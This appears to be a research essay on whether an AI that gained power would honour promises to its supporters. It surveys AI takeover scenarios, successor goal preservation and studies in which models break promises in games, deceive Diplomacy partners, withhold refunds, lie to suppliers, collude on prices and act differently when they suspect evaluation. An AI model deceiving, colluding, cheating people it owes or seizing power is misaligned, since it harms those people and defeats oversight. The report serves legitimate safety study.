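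Supporters might be paid more if the ruler's copies competed for power. A rival copy with the ruler's preferences and records would presumably keep the same supporters, which would remove the ruler's incumbency advantage. In the earlier example, the ruler would have to pay each supporter 100 coins today instead of 50.5 to match a rival copy's offer. Copies that shared an impersonal goal would have no reason to bid against each other. Their rule would be more stable, but they could pay their supporters less.

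Copies that cooperate with each other will not necessarily be honest with anyone else. If the original would have abandoned the colonel once the square was clear, its copies would too, however loyal they were to each other. Even if the original would have paid him, the copy he approached in September might reply that a different copy had made the promise. He could guard against this by insisting that every copy was liable for what any of them promised, as partners in a firm can be liable for the firm's debts.

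Shulman suggests a way to enforce agreements between groups of copies that distrust each other. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would monitor everyone for violations. Any inspector could report a violation on its own, and regular resets would stop inspectors from taking secrets back to their own side. Human supporters could not copy themselves, so they would need human inspectors or an AI that they had good reason to trust.

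### A retrained or more capable version

A later version is the hardest case, because it may have neither the memory nor the goals of the AI that made the promise. Its makers can easily give it records of earlier promises, but it might regard those promises as someone else's obligations.

A later version of the AI ruler that cared nothing about its predecessor might still pay its predecessor's debts if it needed the creditors. An engineer owed 100 coins could expect payment if her future work was worth more than that to the new version. Supporters could strengthen this incentive by agreeing to treat a default by any version as a default by all of them. But a new version may be able to do the engineer's job itself, in which case she would lose her protection when it took over.

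A more capable version of an AI ruler would also be an especially dangerous heir. Tullock's solution works because the crown prince can expect to outlive the king, but an AI ruler has no natural death. If the ruler never meant to step down, a successor that wanted power for itself would gain nothing by waiting.

A fixed retirement date would help by giving the successor a reason to wait. Suppose a successor that cannot die is due to take over permanently in 20 years. A coup now has an even chance of success, and a failed coup would leave the successor with nothing. If β is its yearly discount factor, it will wait if β²⁰ is greater than 0.5, which requires a β above about 0.97. If the handover is only two years away, a β of about 0.71 is enough. But a more capable successor might have a 90 per cent chance of winning, and it would then need a β of about 0.95 to wait even two years. The rulers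 studied by Li and colleagues named heirs they could still remove, but an AI could not count on removing a system stronger than itself.

None of this matters if the new version has the same impersonal goals as the old one, because it would then have no reason to rebel. Researchers disagree about whether an AI could ensure that a new version shared its goals.

### Whether an AI could pass on its goals

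Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might build the kind of lasting institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible in *AGI and Lock-in*. People would write a constitution, train an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. They would also store copies of its weights in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, people could reload the original and have it check whether those AIs were still faithful to the constitution. No human institution has been able to consult founders who died centuries earlier.

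Preserving goals would be simpler still if they were separate from the rest of the AI. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports Shulman's view that a large mind could store its values in a small file using few resources. An AI built this way could improve its skills without changing the file. Today's AI systems have no such file because, as Salib notes, whatever goals they have are spread throughout their weights.

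Salib argues that an AI trying to improve itself would face the same danger that people face in building AI. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' standard, but it is also a powerful rival to the AI that built it, because it wants to use the metal for casting instead of bending.

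Experiments have produced simple examples of this kind of error. Salib describes a system that earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. Even an AI that designed its successor's rewards carefully could make the same mistake as those researchers.

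Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which the strong can take everything from the weak. A paper-clip AI starts with no power and wants some. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would take its resources, leaving it with no clips, so the paper-clip AI never switches it on. It would switch on a research AI, which cannot take anything from it by force.

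The result depends on those assumptions. In his model of a tax-collecting AI, Thompson simply assumes that the AI is strong enough to control its sub-agents. Gans considers giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it seizes, but argues that it might keep accumulating power in case it needed more later. He also recognises that a single AI might improve itself without creating a separate specialist. He writes that his paper cannot answer whether that AI could bind its improved self to its original goals, which is the main question for supporters.

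The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Forethought's plan begins with an AI that people have successfully aligned, so it has the goals they intended. Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successors could improve itself safely, but expects that ability to come late. He distinguishes an AI's ability to improve itself from its abilities to recognise the danger of doing so and to align the improved version. Recognising the danger looks easiest, because it is part of solving alignment and seems to need only some of the skills that self-improvement requires, and alignment looks hardest. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI of roughly human ability would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment.

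While the AI held off on improving itself, supporters would deal with the same AI that had made them the promise. If it later solved alignment, its successors would share its goals. Supporters would be worst off if the AI saw no danger and improved itself before solving alignment, because it might then replace itself with something whose goals neither it nor they could predict.

Salib predicts that AI progress will pause at around human level if AIs get to decide. So far people have decided when to build new models, so continued progress does not refute his prediction. Even an AI ruler might not be able to pause, since a rival could then overtake it. Salib thinks AIs could agree to avoid such a race, perhaps by reading each other's programs, but the agreement would have to include any human developers still building new systems.

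Small errors could add up even if an AI tested each upgrade on copies of itself, as *Honorable AI* suggests. If each upgrade has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the AI's intention to pay the colonel, the intention has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten upgrades. If the chance at each upgrade is 99.9 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten is 99 per cent. Reloading the original AI to inspect the upgraded one would catch some errors, but the original would be judging a more capable system, which might have learned to give the answers the original wanted.

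Preserving an AI's goals would help its supporters only if those goals included keeping its word. A ruler that planned to cheat them in ten years could pass that plan on to later versions just as reliably. The sceptics warn that an immature AI cannot bind the mind it grows into. That warning applies to an honest AI that fails to preserve its goals, but the colonel would be no better off with a dishonest AI that succeeded.

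### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test how well a commitment survives retraining. They could train a model to keep a certain kind of promise even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, then retrain it repeatedly for unrelated skills and measure after each round how often it still kept such promises. If nearly all such models kept their promises through ten rounds, Salib's concern would look less serious, at least for ordinary upgrades. If the rate fell steadily, supporters would know roughly how many upgrades a promise would likely survive, and could ask for it to be fulfilled before then.

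A second experiment could test whether an older model can tell when its successors' goals have been changed. One team would train several more capable successors, secretly changing the goals of half of them and rewarding those for hiding the change. The original model would then try to identify the altered ones. If it succeeded even when the successors were far more capable, the case for lasting goals would be much stronger. If its success rate fell to chance as the difference in capability grew, an AI ruler would have as much trouble trusting its heir as Elizabeth I did.

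The simplest test for copies would be to offer a model a choice between a small gain that it controlled and a larger one that went to an identical copy. A model that consistently chose the larger gain, even when that meant its own deletion, would behave like a member of Shulman's groups. The choice would have to affect a task the model was working on, because a model trained on text about such groups might give the expected answer to a hypothetical question.

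## Whether today's AI systems keep promises and stick to goals

No AI has yet been able to reward or cheat people who brought it to power. But language models already make smaller promises to other players in economic games and to customers of simulated businesses, and researchers have counted how often they break them. These counts are evidence about whether models keep their word out of something like honour or only while it is useful, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a powerful AI. Supporters also need an AI to keep pursuing the aims it had when it made the promise, and researchers have measured this separately.

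### Promises in economic games

Suppose three players each have 5 tokens and can put some of them into a shared pool, which then grows by half and is split equally among them. If everyone puts in 5 tokens, each ends up with 7.5. If one player promises 5 tokens but puts in none, while the other two put in 5 each, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on this game and five others. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its real move. In 56.6 per cent of scenarios, the model's move differed from the one it had announced. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and it hardly changed between groups of three and groups of five.

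Models broke promises much more often when they stood to gain. They did so 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only by making it worse off. When breaking a promise would hurt both the model and the group, the rate was 19 per cent. The models showed some restraint when others would be harmed, but not enough for a supporter to rely on.

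The study's design probably raised these rates. The prompts told the models to maximise their payout and did not tell them to honour their announcements. The researchers also chose the announcements, so a model that broke one was not really going back on its own word. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too.

A second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action.

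No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games, so results from a single game could mislead about a model's reliability. When all five players were Claude Opus 4.6, they kept every promise in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever works least, but broke 62 per cent of their promises in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama's rate of broken promises ranged from 10 per cent in a game about overfishing to 98.6 per cent in one about a crowded bar.

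The rate of broken promises overstates how often models betrayed anyone, because some of the broken promises did no harm. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each ends up with 3 coins if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one, but any single diner gains by ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke its promises 97 per cent of the time, and its players ordered the expensive dish round after round. Llama broke 98 per cent of its promises, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

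The two experiments differ on whether models know they are breaking promises. In the ten-round games with the most broken promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaks followed a private plan to announce one thing and do another. In the one-shot games, the researchers had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of it showed little sign that the model playing had noticed it was breaking one. Part of the difference must come from the instructions, since each model in the ten-round games was asked to plan its announcement and action together. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice. Unnoticed promise-breaking would be harder for an AI ruler's supporters to guard against, because they would find no signs of betrayal in the model's reasoning.

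### The last round, and players who can see everything

In theory, players should cheat most in the last round of a repeated game, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The ten-round games showed no general surge in cheating at the end. In the shared-pool game, Claude broke nearly all its promises in the first round and only 8 per cent in the last. In the game where the result depends on whoever works least, Llama's rate of broken promises fell from 72 to 10 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 57 to 11 per cent. The only rate that rose was GPT-5.2's in the volunteering game, which went from 10 per cent to more than a third by the fifth round, as other players showed they were willing to volunteer.

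This is weak evidence that an AI ruler would keep its final promises. The models seem to have reacted to what had just happened, as Kimi K2's programs did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. A model that does not think about the end of the game has no reason to cheat at that point, but an AI able to govern would surely think that far ahead.

After each round, the players saw everyone's announcements and actions and rated how much they trusted each other, from 1 to 5. Claude's average rating in the shared-pool game rose from 1.0 to 4.2 as its players became more honest, while GPT-5.2's stayed close to 1 in the restaurant game. Trust followed conduct when all the players could see it, which is what a court in Myerson's sense is meant to achieve. But seeing everything did not protect players in mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as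 talk. Shi and colleagues found that the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to coalition politics, because players need allies to advance and usually have to turn on them to win. In 2022 Meta built an AI called Cicero to play it and trained it to be largely honest with its partners. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend that sea, and told Germany once England believed it. Training for honesty did not stop Cicero from making a false promise to an ally it was about to attack, though a single game can't show how often it did this.

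### Promises that anyone can cancel

An AI may also drop a promise because somebody tells it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a simulated workplace chat, where an AI agent has made a promise to one colleague and only that colleague should be able to release the agent from it. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake of keeping a promise after the colleague had released them from it. Nearly all the models resumed a released promise when a bystander told them to.

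An official who disliked the colonel could exploit this by telling the AI ruler that it no longer owed him a ministry. The AI would then break its promise without intending to cheat. The replies in the simulated chat were scripted, though, and a real colleague might have objected in time. This fault also looks easier to correct than dishonesty, because developers could require the AI to check who is speaking before it cancels a promise.

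### A year of running a vending machine

Business simulations test whether models keep promises over a longer period, while handling many other demands. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, made *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The model negotiates with suppliers and answers customers by email. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

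Customers in this simulation have already paid and can do little if the machine sells them something bad. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund of $3.50 and never sent it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives the model's reason as "every dollar matters". According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model also won a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it bought only from them, when it had been ordering from the supplier's competitors.

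Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers only $8.54 in total across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, without a clear penalty. A purely self-interested ruler would treat supporters who could not hurt it the same way.

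Opus 5 also broke agreements with rivals that could retaliate. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces with competing machines, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. These are awkward examples of bad faith because price-fixing agreements are often illegal and customers gain when they collapse. The unpaid refunds are a better guide to how a model treats people it owes.

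Andon Labs' reports on five Claude models during 2026 show no steady improvement.

| Claude model | Month of report | Promises and lies | Price-fixing with rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | February | Never sent a promised refund; lied to suppliers | Organised a cartel |
| Opus 4.8 | May | No deception found | Took part less than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June | Lied to a supplier about a rival's quote | Started collusion |
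| Opus 5 | August | Broke truces; invented suppliers' bids; paid almost no refunds | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds | Considered it about 30 times and always refused |

The model with the best record on honesty may not be the most reassuring. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that Opus 4.8 held back from lying because it feared the consequences, not because it thought lying was wrong. Motives are hard to infer from a model's reasoning, but if this is right, the same model might lie once it had nothing to fear. Fable 5 tried to create the kind of dependence that would remove such fears, planning to make a competitor rely on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

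A very capable model can pursue profit for a simulated year without lying. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests and made the most money, $15,515 on average. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 but lied to suppliers and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 made only $9,235. It once took the prices it had really paid, cut each by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Simple errors do not explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra may have earned more because it is better at business, so its result does not prove that honesty increases profit.

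The models had instructions to make money, and in the Arena to make more than their rivals. They could raise concerns with management through only one channel, which returned an automatic reply. Different instructions might produce better behaviour. TechRepublic cites other research in which telling AI managers plainly not to coerce anyone reduced their worst conduct. A company can give its AI such an instruction, but an AI ruler's supporters might have no say in its instructions.

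### What makes an agent abandon its goal

The vending simulations also show that agents can now stick to a task for longer. Earlier agents sometimes broke down completely in long simulations. Over a few months, the average balance of xAI's Grok models rose from $35 to $10,537. But these models had only one goal, and nobody tried to talk them out of it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether AI agents stick to a goal when exposed to competing ones. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, had it trade in a simulated stock market, and measured how far its choices moved away from a neutral baseline. Every agent drifted to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

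Agents drifted from their goals more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when the simulation deliberately pressured them to change course. One cause appears to be that agents tended to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions, and did so more the further they were into a run.

In some of these tests, the agent first had to pursue a second goal as a means to its real one. An AI ruler would probably have to do the same. Suppose it sincerely intends to reward its supporters but must first spend five years securing its power. By then, its records would be full of decisions that put security first. If it copies its past behavior, it might keep making such decisions and never reward its supporters, even though it never decided to cheat them.

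Newer models resist this drift better, but they can still pick it up from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a repeat of the trading test in which most newer models kept to their goal, even under pressure. The researchers then gave the models the transcript of a weaker agent that had already drifted and asked them to carry on from there. Many continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An AI that took over a government's files from a less reliable system might likewise pick up that system's habits, even with clear instructions to do otherwise.

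An AI whose goals never drifted could still break its promises. Opus 5 withheld refunds because it stuck to its assigned goal of making money. Stable goals help an AI ruler's supporters only if paying them is one of those goals or serves one. If the AI's goals are hostile to them, some drift might even improve their chances.

### Whether people's trust follows reliability

An AI ruler would need people to believe its promises, whether or not it kept them. Experiments on trust in AI mostly concern advice, information and companionship, but they suggest that people often trust an AI for reasons that have little to do with how reliable it is.

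In the main experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large sample of Americans judged answers from AI search engines. On average, they trusted these answers less than ordinary search results, but links and citations increased their trust, even when the links were wrong or the AI had invented them. An AI can easily fake these signs of reliability. An AI ruler could similarly produce contracts, audits and records of past payments, and many supporters might never check them.

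An AI can also win a stranger's trust through conversation, without a record of keeping promises. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent agreed to install an app when the AI asked, compared with 18 per cent when the human asked. Participants did not know which partner was the AI, so the experiment does not show how much they would trust a partner they knew was an AI.

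Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. In an experiment described in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), participants read 30 situations and chose whom to ask for guidance, from options that included an AI, a friend and a priest. Those who trusted other people less were more likely to choose the AI. Supporters also compare a ruler with its rivals, so an AI might win support most easily where human leaders had often broken their promises.

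In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Most of them had never used a modern chatbot, so attitudes may have changed a good deal since. Respondents also risked nothing by answering, whereas the colonel would be risking his career and perhaps his life.

### Why behaviour in tests may not carry over

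Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's aims are what its developers intended. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same way in either case. But anyone who relies on such tests needs to know whether the suspicion changed the results.

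Tests that look like safety checks may make models look more reliable than they are, because a model that thinks researchers are checking its honesty may keep promises that it would otherwise break. Tests that look like games may have the opposite effect, because a model may break promises if it thinks nobody real will suffer. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 considered whether it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so the vending results may make models look worse than they would be with real customers.

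Real businesses avoid this problem but so far provide little data. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and run them with real money. In December 2026, the ventures on its page included a funeral programme printing service that had made two sales and lost $503, and several others with no more than four sales each. These businesses have made too few promises for anyone to calculate a reliable rate of keeping them.

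None of these tests gave a model power over the people it dealt with. The vending customers could not force it to pay, but it still needed suppliers and future buyers, and the researchers could end the simulation at any time. METR's reviewers had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's models, because much of their reassurance came from what the models could not yet do. Both admirers and critics of an AI would expect it to behave well while it needs people, so its good behavior in that situation is not evidence for either side.

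### The nearest experiment to a ruler who no longer needs anyone

A more informative experiment would have an AI depend on real people for a while and then stop needing them. A model could run several online businesses with real money and hire 300 freelancers, promising each a $100 bonus in three months, payable from its own budget. Shortly before the bonuses were due, the researchers would randomly divide the freelancers into three groups. The model would still need the first group's work. It would get software that could replace the other two groups, but the second group could post public reviews that would drive away customers, while the third would have no way to complain or warn anyone.

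If the model paid 95 per cent of the bonuses in every group, that would be evidence of something like honour. If it paid 95 per cent in the first group, 90 in the second and 30 in the third, its promise-keeping would depend mainly on whether people could punish it. The researchers could repeat the test with larger bonuses to find out how large a bonus the model would still pay, and with longer delays to see whether it forgot its promises or drifted from them.

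The experimenters would have to pay anyone the model cheated and get the freelancers' consent in advance. There is a precedent in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), whose participants signed a waiver accepting that an AI might lie to them and learned the correct answers afterwards. The model might still guess that it was in an experiment, and the experimenters could still switch it off. Widespread cheating would therefore be stronger evidence than a perfect record, which a cautious but dishonest model might also produce.

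The same experiment could test whether people judged the model's reliability correctly. Halfway through, the researchers could offer to buy each freelancer's promised bonus for a guaranteed sum. A freelancer who would accept $60 but not $50 values the promise at between $50 and $60. If freelancers in the third group asked for as much as those in the first, even though the model was going to pay far fewer of them, their trust would not reflect how reliable the model was.
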